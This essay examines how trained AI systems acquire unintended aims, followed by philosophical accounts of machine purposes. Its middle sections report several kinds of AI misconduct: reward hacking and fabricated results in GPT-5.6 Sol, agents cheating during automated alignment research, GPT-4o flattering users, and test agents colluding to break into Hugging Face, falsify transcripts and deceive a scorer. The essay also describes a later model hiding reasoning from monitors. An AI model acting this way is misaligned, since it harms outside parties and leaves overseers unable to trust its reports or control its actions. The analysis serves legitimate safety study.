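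Larger Qwen3 models made more coherent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to become less coherent, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model makes fewer errors. In the yes-or-no example, a model's incoherence would rise from 0.2 to 0.8 if it improved from 20% to 80% correct, because it would no longer have a consistent wrong answer. Hägele and colleagues mainly use a different measure, but they too note that this can happen.

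This cannot explain the effect of long reasoning. When they split the attempts at each question by length, the longer and shorter groups were about equally accurate, but errors in the longer group were much less coherent. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence, so unusually long reasoning may be a sign that the model is lost rather than the cause of the incoherence.

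Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for difficult tasks with a known right answer. It applies less to a model that has learned to cheat, since Jose and Stastny's models cheated nearly every time. The two findings are also compatible with the ordered preferences that Mazeika and colleagues found. A model that chooses x over y 73% of the time clearly prefers x on average but still chooses y more than a quarter of the time.

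### Repairing models automatically

Developers want to remove bad tendencies from models whether or not those tendencies amount to goals. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and flattery, in models with roughly two to seven billion parameters. Five agents at a time worked for up to 48 hours, reading the research literature, proposing training methods, trying each one for about half an hour and sharing their results.

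On each test, Chen and colleagues measured the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. Going from 0.6 to 0.8 on a test with a maximum of 1, for example, scores 0.5. They combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that did nothing for one test would score zero overall, even if it perfected the others. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

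For each of the ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Agents that worked towards a single test found no method that generalised. Variety had also helped in the maze experiments.

After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 human researchers on all seven failures the humans addressed. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts.

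Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, some built training data that imitated the test, and some concealed that they had broken a rule.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) is about undetected cheating and mistakes. It argues that much alignment research involves judgements that people cannot easily check, so automated work could contain systematic errors and still look convincing. Chen and colleagues had an easier problem than finding an unintended goal that nobody has thought to test for, because they chose failures for which good tests already existed.

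## Unintended aims observed in AI systems in use and in large-scale tests

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users. The model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers deliberately built most of the misbehaving language models described so far, but this one came from a company's ordinary training and reached the public.

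### A model that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to the way the company combined its reward signals. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI rates each answer on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and weights each rating. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The clicks probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

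A hypothetical example shows how user feedback could train a system to flatter. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.8. If clicks carry 20% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.82 to 0.72. If they carry 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.75 to 0.70, and training will make flattery more likely.

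On this account, the fault lay in the specification, as with the claw that only appeared to grasp a ball. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and the company did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery went away.

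OpenAI's checks before the release could easily have missed the problem. It gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions, partly by counting the same kind of clicks that had helped to train the model. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well. Some expert testers thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and relied on the users' favourable reactions.

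It is less clear that GPT-4o had the *goal* of pleasing people. One test is whether a model becomes blunter with someone who plainly dislikes praise, as a model with that goal should, or keeps praising them out of habit. Eshuijs and colleagues trained models that did treat users differently according to what each group rewarded. OpenAI published no such comparison for GPT-4o, so its account supports only the weaker claim that training had changed the model's general manner. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by editing the system prompt, so an instruction could partly override the change.

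### A score that depended on how testers counted cheating

In June 2026, METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI models can do, had trouble with a model that exploited its tests. METR's main measure is the *50% time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes about half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks much faster than a person would, and, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains, the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

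METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test or doing something the task forbids. In some runs, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or found source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how it treated these runs.

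| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. When it excluded the cheating runs, it had no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which implies that it had detected cheating in every run of those tasks.

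These runs show that Sol often went for a high score when it could get one without doing the task as intended. They are weaker evidence that it had a lasting goal of scoring well. METR thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats, and a model told only to make some tests pass might reasonably not know which methods its users would reject. Wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation if other models cheated less on the same tasks. But a more capable model will also notice more loopholes, so a higher rate of cheating could reflect greater skill as well as a stronger inclination to cheat.

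Sol also misbehaved outside METR's tests. In a document on the GPT-5.6 models, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". Ambiguous wording is a poor excuse for fabrication, since few people who ask for research would accept invented findings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a piece of data, called a *flag*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to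 release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been trying to do (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

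The agents were told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would fail. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the flags another way. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, because OpenAI's scorer did not check how they were obtained. But the agents had read the published description of ExploitGym and assumed that the scorer would check, so they spent the following days looking for a way to make it look as if they had used the intended flaw.

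That mistake makes the incident unusually informative. As with moving the coin, it separated aims that would normally lead to the same actions.

| Possible aim | What an agent with this aim should do once it has the flag |
|---|---|
| Complete the task as instructed | Keep trying the intended flaw, or report that the task is impossible |
| Obtain the flag | Submit it and stop |
| Get a pass from the scorer | Look for a way to satisfy the check that it expects |
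| Gain access to other systems for its own sake | Keep breaking into systems, whether or not this could affect the result |

Much of the agents' behavior fits the aim of getting a passing score. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, hoping to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. Many of the agents had already decided their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions.

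The investigators also had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
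| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The figures for the scorer and for solutions are too close to show which mattered more. When limited to one main reason per agent, the system chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues say that these two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another agent's records in order to see how the scorer had treated them. They did not have time to check the classifications in detail. All 100 agents came from a single hour, so agents that joined earlier or later could have had different reasons.

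OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives a different motive, that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but the disagreement is smaller than it looks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says that many agents continued the attack because of their assumptions about the scorer, although they had found the right flag days before. The inference that the agents wanted a pass is better supported than the claim about what they hoped to find at Hugging Face, because it rests on what they did after obtaining the flag as well as on the reasons they wrote down.

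One agent's behaviour also suggests that breaking into systems was only a means to an end. This agent, which coordinated much of the work on the message board, had sent other agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software in its test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. The general decline in the attack is harder to interpret, because many of the agents' runs ended at the same moment, probably when an outside process shut them down.

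### Was a new goal needed?

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their transcripts that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded otherwise. One agent reasoned that the user had authorised an attack only on the test's own server. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had only been completing a task and might not have regarded their behaviour as cheating, but the transcripts contradict the second claim. Ambiguous instructions therefore do not explain this incident well, although they may explain some of the cheating in METR's tests.

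Faulty tests explain more of the agents' behavior. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and Wijk and colleagues think that many tasks were impossible to complete with the intended flaw. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as any other task. An agent that wanted to attack other companies for its own reasons would have had no particular reason to wait for an impossible task.

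A week after the attack, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained for long tasks that had failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, added new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. It pointed out that a model has more opportunities to do something unwanted the longer it works. If the chance of an unwanted action were 1% in each hour, for example, the chance of at least one would be about 10% over 10 hours and 63% over 100 hours, even if the model's aims stayed the same.

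More opportunities cannot fully explain the agents' behavior in ExploitGym, because the agents often turned to methods further outside their instructions as they went on. But a new goal isn't needed to explain this change. An agent that is trying to pass and tries the permitted methods first will have only forbidden ones left after a few days.

These explanations account for the agents' persistence, but not for their willingness to accept a pass they had not earned. An agent that was merely persistent at its assigned task would have kept trying the intended flaw. OpenAI looked for the source of this willingness in the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set a particular time for a social media post, although the page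 offered no way to do so. It found another way to change the time and was also rewarded.

Rewards like these would strengthen a tendency to get round a task that cannot be done as set, which is what happened in the test. The fault would again lie in the specification. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs that contributed to the research model. This is useful evidence, but it shows only a correlation. OpenAI searched the record after the incident, using a monitoring system it had improved to detect this kind of behaviour. It didn't report training a similar model without the faulty rewards.

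### Agents that helped one another

Some agents did things that could not improve their own results. Some volunteered for experiments likely to end their own runs, so that other agents could learn about the scorer. Others left notes for agents that would still be running after they had stopped. In their reasoning, these agents referred to their "peers" and to a "collective".

OpenAI suggests that this behaviour came from training in which agents shared a task, had a tool for working together on it, and benefited from cooperating. At ExploitGym the agents had different tasks and no such tool, but they still cooperated. One agent at first objected to running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board, which it treated as permission. Similarly, the game-playing agent had learned to follow a helpful partner and then followed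 a misleading one.

If OpenAI is right, helping other agents is a better candidate for goal misgeneralization than cheating is. However, OpenAI also found that agents in training had sometimes set up unofficial ways to communicate and that training had reinforced this, so training may have rewarded part of the behaviour directly. Some of the help could also have a simpler motive, since an agent with an impossible task gave up little by ending its run. One such agent wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question. According to The Decoder, METR had urged that investigations of such incidents cover whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour.

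More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack joined it, but some refused on ethical grounds. When one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first dropped it. The same model could therefore reach opposite decisions in similar circumstances. An account of its goals has to allow for this variation, and for the fact that the agents still applied ethical limits to emailing a stranger after they had broken into a company's servers.

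### Reading an aim from the record of an incident

Records of real incidents can reveal combinations of causes that researchers did not know to look for, and the agents in them have been through a developer's actual training. An experimenter would probably not have thought of 1,200 agents sharing notes about a check that did not exist. But the investigators could not rerun the test with one thing changed. OpenAI had quarantined the research model, and they could not query it. The obvious experiment would be to tell some agents truthfully that only the flag counted. If the agents were trying to pass, those told this would be expected to submit the flag and leave Hugging Face alone.

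The investigators also lacked a proper comparison group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but most of the transcripts came from a search for agents that had used the message board. The other agents may have had the same aims but never found the board, had tasks they could solve, or noticed the board and ignored it. This makes it hard to tell what set apart the agents that used it.

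After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model breaks into other systems during ExploitGym tasks. It found that this tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Whatever aim the agents had, it depended heavily on their circumstances. This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary use, but researchers have found that a behaviour that disappears under one prompt can return under another.

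The evidence about motives comes largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may leave out whatever produced an action. There are some grounds for trusting it here. Training models on how their reasoning looks would encourage them to disguise it, and METR reports that OpenAI avoids doing this. The agents also wrote openly about deceiving the scorer. They wrote much less about hiding from people, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were trying to escape human control, although the investigators say their searches could have missed a few clear cases.

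At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts the investigators examined also showed an interest in altering those transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts. Every falsified entry that Wijk and colleagues found was an obvious trial, but they could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI's technical report, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its scorers and monitors use.

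There was also too much material for three people to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the transcripts. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which could make its motives sound better than they were. OpenAI decided what data to provide and could remove anything that was not public. Wijk and colleagues add that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

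Developers also publish their own assessments, which are often more favourable. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. This may well be true, since the company had by then changed its training in response to such failures. But according to Transformer, OpenAI also says that Astra is harder to monitor, is very aware of being tested and can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information.

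METR had anticipated this difficulty when it tested Sol in June. It found Sol's open cheating reassuring in one respect, because a developer that could detect such behaviour would probably also detect something worse. It warned that a later model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since training could have taught it to avoid detection. A model that had lost its unwanted aims and one that had learned to hide them would both probably get better test results, and METR says that telling them apart requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. METR's own review of Sol did not provide that kind of oversight. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have stopped it from publishing any conclusion about risk that depended on private information.

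## Whether trained AI systems have purposes of their own

The agents that broke into Hugging Face acted as if they were trying to get a pass from the scorer, and knowing this helps predict what similar agents will do. But their behaviour doesn't show that getting a pass was one of their purposes, in the sense that Millikan says avoiding soap is one of the rat's purposes. A purpose sets a standard that behaviour can fail to meet. A trained program could get that standard from its training or from the people who build and use it, or it might have no purpose at all.

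### Functions without goals

Butlin argues that training can make a program subject to standards, but that only some kinds of training give it a goal. One of his examples is AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. For each training picture, AlexNet gave every category a probability, and the training procedure adjusted the network to make the correct label more likely. Training tended to preserve any pattern of activity that occurred with pictures of pandas and led to the answer "panda". Such a pattern therefore has the function of picking out pandas, and AlexNet fails if it calls a panda a bear. But Butlin holds that AlexNet has a function only in the way that a heart does, and pursues no goal.

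He contrasts AlexNet with DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen image and the score. After each move, DQN received the change in score and the next screen, but not the correct move. Because the next screen depended partly on its own move, DQN could learn that a move can be worth making for what it leads to. Suppose one move scores 1 point and leads to no further points, while another scores nothing but makes it possible to score 10 points on the next move. If points count for 10% less with each step of delay, DQN will learn to value the first move at 1 and the second at 9. AlexNet could not learn anything like this because its answers never affected which picture came next.

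Butlin concludes that a system is an agent, and so has goals, if it meets two conditions:

1. It has learned to respond differently to different inputs.
2. The process that shaped its responses used information about how they affect later inputs, and worked to increase some kind of feedback, such as a score, over a whole series of steps.

A robot programmed to follow the best route through one maze doesn't meet the first condition. A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best generally doesn't meet the second, because its choices don't change the situation it faces next.

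These conditions concern a program's history, so a program keeps its goals after engineers stop its learning, as past learning still explains its moves. (Kenton and colleagues attributed agency to such a program only together with its training process.) A program can also behave exactly like an agent without being one. If engineers recorded DQN's moves and used AlexNet's training method to make another network reproduce them, the copy would play just as well. Butlin would not count the copy as an agent, because its own training did not depend on what each move led to.

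This distinction is meant to identify which systems have goals that they can succeed or fail at. It doesn't help predict behaviour, because DQN and its copy would do the same things. Butlin also says he is not trying to capture the difference between goal-directed and habitual behaviour in animals, so a system can have a goal in his sense and still act from habit.

Dretske, whose theory Butlin builds on, claimed in 1993 that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible. According to Butlin, Dretske thought that intelligence has to come from learning and that nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Butlin finds this surprising because Dretske had discussed learning in neural networks in *Explaining Behavior*. Dretske's view also seems to conflict with the example of the coin agent. Engineers wrote its learning procedure, but the agent learned its habit of running right from the levels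 it played.

### Language models before and after reward

Butlin argued in 2022 that a language model trained only to predict text is not an agent. During such training, the model's guess has no effect on the next word, because the text is already written. When people later use the model to write, each word it produces becomes part of the text it continues from, so it would be useful to choose words for what they make possible later. But the model had no opportunity to learn this in training. Looking ahead at possible continuations would not make it an agent either, if it did this only to predict the next word better. Butlin imagines a chatbot that could become an agent. It would predict how a user might reply to each possible answer, judge the resulting conversations and choose its answers accordingly.

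Developers now train most leading models heavily on reward after pre-training. In the simplest form of this training, a model writes an answer, receives a score and goes on to an unrelated question, which makes it a borderline case of agency. If each word counts as an output, then each one affects what the model sees before it produces the next, and training rewards the whole series. If the complete answer counts as a single output, the model is in much the same position as the program choosing between slot machines. Butlin mentions InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained in this way, but does not say whether it is an agent.

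Models trained on longer tasks are clearer cases. Such a model may run a command, read the result, decide what to do next and receive a reward only at the end. OpenAI's research model was trained this way, including in the exercise where it copied software it was supposed to recreate. Models like this appear to meet both of Butlin's conditions, at least for the behaviour that such training shaped. The same model might pursue a goal when it works through a programming task but merely continue a text when it writes a poem.

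On this account, the model pursues reward, since the behaviour's contribution to reward explains why training kept it. This has the awkward implication that a reward-hacking model, which learned to cheat because cheating earned reward, succeeds by its own standard when it cheats, even though it fails its users.

### What language models were selected to track

Philosophers also disagree about whether training gives a language model functions that concern the world or only text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) takes the most sceptical position. It argues that fine-tuning, like pre-training, teaches a model to predict pieces of text, so if the model has any implicit intention, it is to predict the next piece correctly.

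Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that fine-tuning on human feedback can connect a model's internal states to the world in the way that meaning requires. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains their reasoning: people who give feedback are asking the model to make its answers match the facts, so the model could acquire the function of doing that.

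*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper, challenges this step by arguing that a pre-trained model's internal states represent which words tend to occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards what people believe, because training texts and ratings express beliefs. Suppose the people rating answers think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and reward the model for saying so. That answer is a failure if the model's function is to state facts, but a success if its function is to match people's beliefs. The two functions require different answers only when the raters are wrong, and in those cases the model is rewarded for matching their beliefs.

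The challenge is strong for rewards based on human judgement. It is weaker for programming exercises in which the reward depends on running the code, because whether code works doesn't depend on what anyone believes. A model trained on many such exercises has a better claim to functions that concern the world, provided the tests are sound. When Jose and Stastny trained models with incorrect tests, the models learned to pass those tests.

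### Purposes that people supply

A kettle is for boiling water because people make and use it for that, and AI systems might get their purposes the same way. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes that a system has a *deployment function* of doing something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions would therefore have the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict text.

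This proposal faces Hurshman's 2024 objection that engineers' intentions cannot give functions to the individual parts of a trained network, because engineers do not design those parts and usually don't know what they do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* answers with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because some of its minerals form plates that resist cracking. The Romans knew nothing about these plates, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because the plates gave the concrete the durability the Romans wanted. Similarly, a part of a network can get its function from what it contributes to the system's intended job.

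Deployment functions suit researchers who study a network's internal workings, because these researchers want to know how the network will perform in its current use. But different people use the same system for different things. If someone uses a chatbot to write fraudulent emails, writing them becomes one of its deployment functions, and a refusal fails at that function, though it may serve another. A tool can have many functions, so this doesn't refute the proposal, but it does mean that deployment functions cannot single out one purpose as the system's own.

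In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popa argues that an AI system's goals belong to the people who research, design and approve it. The system can set its own sub-goals, but these serve goals that people chose. In one of Popa's examples, a toy robot learns to entertain a child by running round the apartment, then collides with the child and injures them. The robot did what its designers intended but violated a safety norm that they should also have built in. In another example, a Mars rover learns new ways to explore and falls into a hole, so it fails at its goal of exploring. Popa holds the designers and the institutions that approved the machine responsible in such cases, even though the machine learned its behaviour.

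We can hold people responsible for a system without treating its goals as theirs. Parents are often responsible for what a small child does, although the child's wants are its own. Popa's idea of sub-goals also doesn't fit a learned goal that conflicts with what the designers wanted. Running right was a way to reach the coin until Langosco and colleagues moved it, and then running right made the system miss the coin.

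Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, list three possible sources of an AI system's purpose without choosing between them:

- what its designers intended;
- whatever would count as survival for the system itself;
- the goal of the people and the AI system considered as a single whole.

They suggest choosing whichever would help people learn the most from the system's outputs. They also describe a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. The programmer later retrains it to minimise the money lost. Suppose the first version misjudged 5 loans in every 100, at a cost of $200,000, and the new one misjudges 8, at a cost of $60,000. The program has become worse at predicting defaults but better at avoiding expensive ones, so whether it now makes more mistakes depends on what it is for.

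In the last stage of Cappelen and Dever's example, the programmer rewards the program for improving the bank's overall finances and no longer knows what it looks for in an application. They argue that saying it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances confuses what the program looks for with why it does so. A human adviser who said he looked for such loans would seem to be hiding his method. Their point also applies to the coin agent. The agent learned to run right because of the coin, but this does not make the coin what it is heading for.

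### Goals that follow from the task

*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) starts from Aristotle's distinction between natural things and artefacts. An oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, but a bed is for sleeping on because a carpenter imposed that end on the wood. To serve that end, the bed must, for example, be stable and roughly flat. Aristotle called this *hypothetical necessity*, meaning that something is necessary if a given end is to be achieved.

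Fourie treats AI systems as complicated artefacts whose ends come from design, training and use. If training rewards a system for planning far ahead and people then put it where resources are scarce, acquiring resources may become necessary for its task, even though nobody asked it to. Fourie argues that such an instrumental goal is not a malfunction, and that developers should expect these goals and manage them, for example by limiting how far ahead a system plans. Other instrumental goals arise by accident, when training and a new situation combine in a way that nobody foresaw.

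Fourie is right that nobody can foresee every such combination. But developers can often remove an unwanted behaviour once they know about it, even if it is not a malfunction. Langosco and colleagues greatly weakened the coin agent's habit by varying a small share of its training levels, without giving up the original task or limiting the agent's ability to plan.

### Is the coin agent like the hoverfly or the rat?

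The coin agent resembles two animals that Millikan discusses, a hoverfly that darts after a bird and a rat that refuses harmless soap. In her view, avoiding soap is one of the rat's purposes, but chasing birds is not one of the hoverfly's. The philosophers were discussing other cases, so the verdicts below on the coin agent are inferences from their accounts.

Millikan's account can plausibly cover software, with the training procedure in place of the rat's learning mechanism. Engineers reuse a training procedure because the programs it produced in the past scored well, so producing high-scoring programs is plausibly its function. It is harder to say whether "run to the right-hand end" follows from the procedure's rule the way "avoid soap" follows from the rat's.

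The rat's inborn rule specifies taste, so one illness after eating soap is enough to determine what the rat must avoid. The training procedure's rule is roughly "make whatever came before a reward more likely in similar situations", which doesn't specify whether moving right or approaching the coin matters. The outcome therefore depended on which was easiest for the network to learn. If engineers did not choose that kind of network because it learns directions readily, then this tendency resembles a by-product. "Always run right" would then be like "chase everything of the right apparent size", in that it describes the behaviour accurately but goes beyond what made the behaviour successful.

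On present evidence, the agent is more like the hoverfly than the rat, because nobody has shown that engineers selected these networks for a preference that would lead to running right. There is still a case for comparing it with the rat. The rat could acquire its purpose without the soap causing its illness, and the agent did run right before every reward. Engineers may also favour networks that learn simple patterns because these usually work. If so, the preference for simplicity would be part of what they selected, and it might lead the agent to run right.

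| Account | Where the standard comes from | What running past the coin is |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | The training procedure's rule, applied to the agent's experience | Probably a failure, but a success if the rule favours direction |
| Shea | The outcome that feedback stabilised | A failure, because the coin produced the reward |
| Butlin | Contribution to reward over a whole level | A failure by the agent's own goal |
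| Organisational view | The needs of a system that maintains itself | Neither, because the program does not maintain itself |
| Deployment functions | What people design, deploy or use the agent to do | A failure at collecting coins, but a success at demonstrating a wrong goal |
| Popa | The goals of the people who made and approved it | A failure at their goal |
| Cappelen and Dever | Any of their three options | It depends on the option |
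| Fourie | An end that people impose | An accident that falls short of that end |

Deployment functions give two results because Langosco and colleagues used the agent to study how agents learn wrong goals, and one that went straight to the coin would have been less useful to them. Cappelen and Dever suggest one might treat survival as the source of purpose. More strangely, that would make running past the coin the agent's purpose, since researchers keep training agents like this one because they go wrong. The same would be true of misbehavior in the language models that researchers build to misbehave.

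Accounts based on training history also have an odd consequence, which is that one of two identical agents can fail where the other succeeds. Suppose the coin agent had an identical twin, trained in exactly the same way except that researchers rewarded it for reaching the right-hand end. If both ran past a coin in the middle of a level, then on these accounts the coin agent would fail and its twin would succeed. Researchers could tell them apart only by checking the training records, because their behavior and networks would be the same. A defender could reply that a perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from.

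### What the verdict changes

If the coin agent's purpose is to reach the coin, running past it is a malfunction, and retraining the agent on more varied levels helps it fulfill that purpose. If its purpose is to run right, it is working properly, and the same retraining gives it a different purpose. In either case, the engineers would retrain it because they want it to reach the coin.

A system can also be equally dangerous on either verdict. Two identical robots might carry medicine in a hospital where the ward has always been at the end of the corridor, one trained with rewards for reaching the ward and the other with rewards for reaching the end of the corridor. If the hospital moved the ward, both robots would still go to the end of the corridor and the patients would go without their medicine, although only the first robot would have failed by the standard of its training. A third robot,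 trained only to copy the others' movements, would have no goal by Butlin's definition, but the patients would still go without their medicine.

Failing by its own standard makes a system safer only if something detects the failure and changes the system's behaviour. The game-playing agent kept following a misleading partner even though it received information about its penalties. A frozen coin agent cannot learn from its mistakes, whatever its purpose. A thermostat has no goal by Butlin's definition, but anyone who notices that the room is cold can adjust it.
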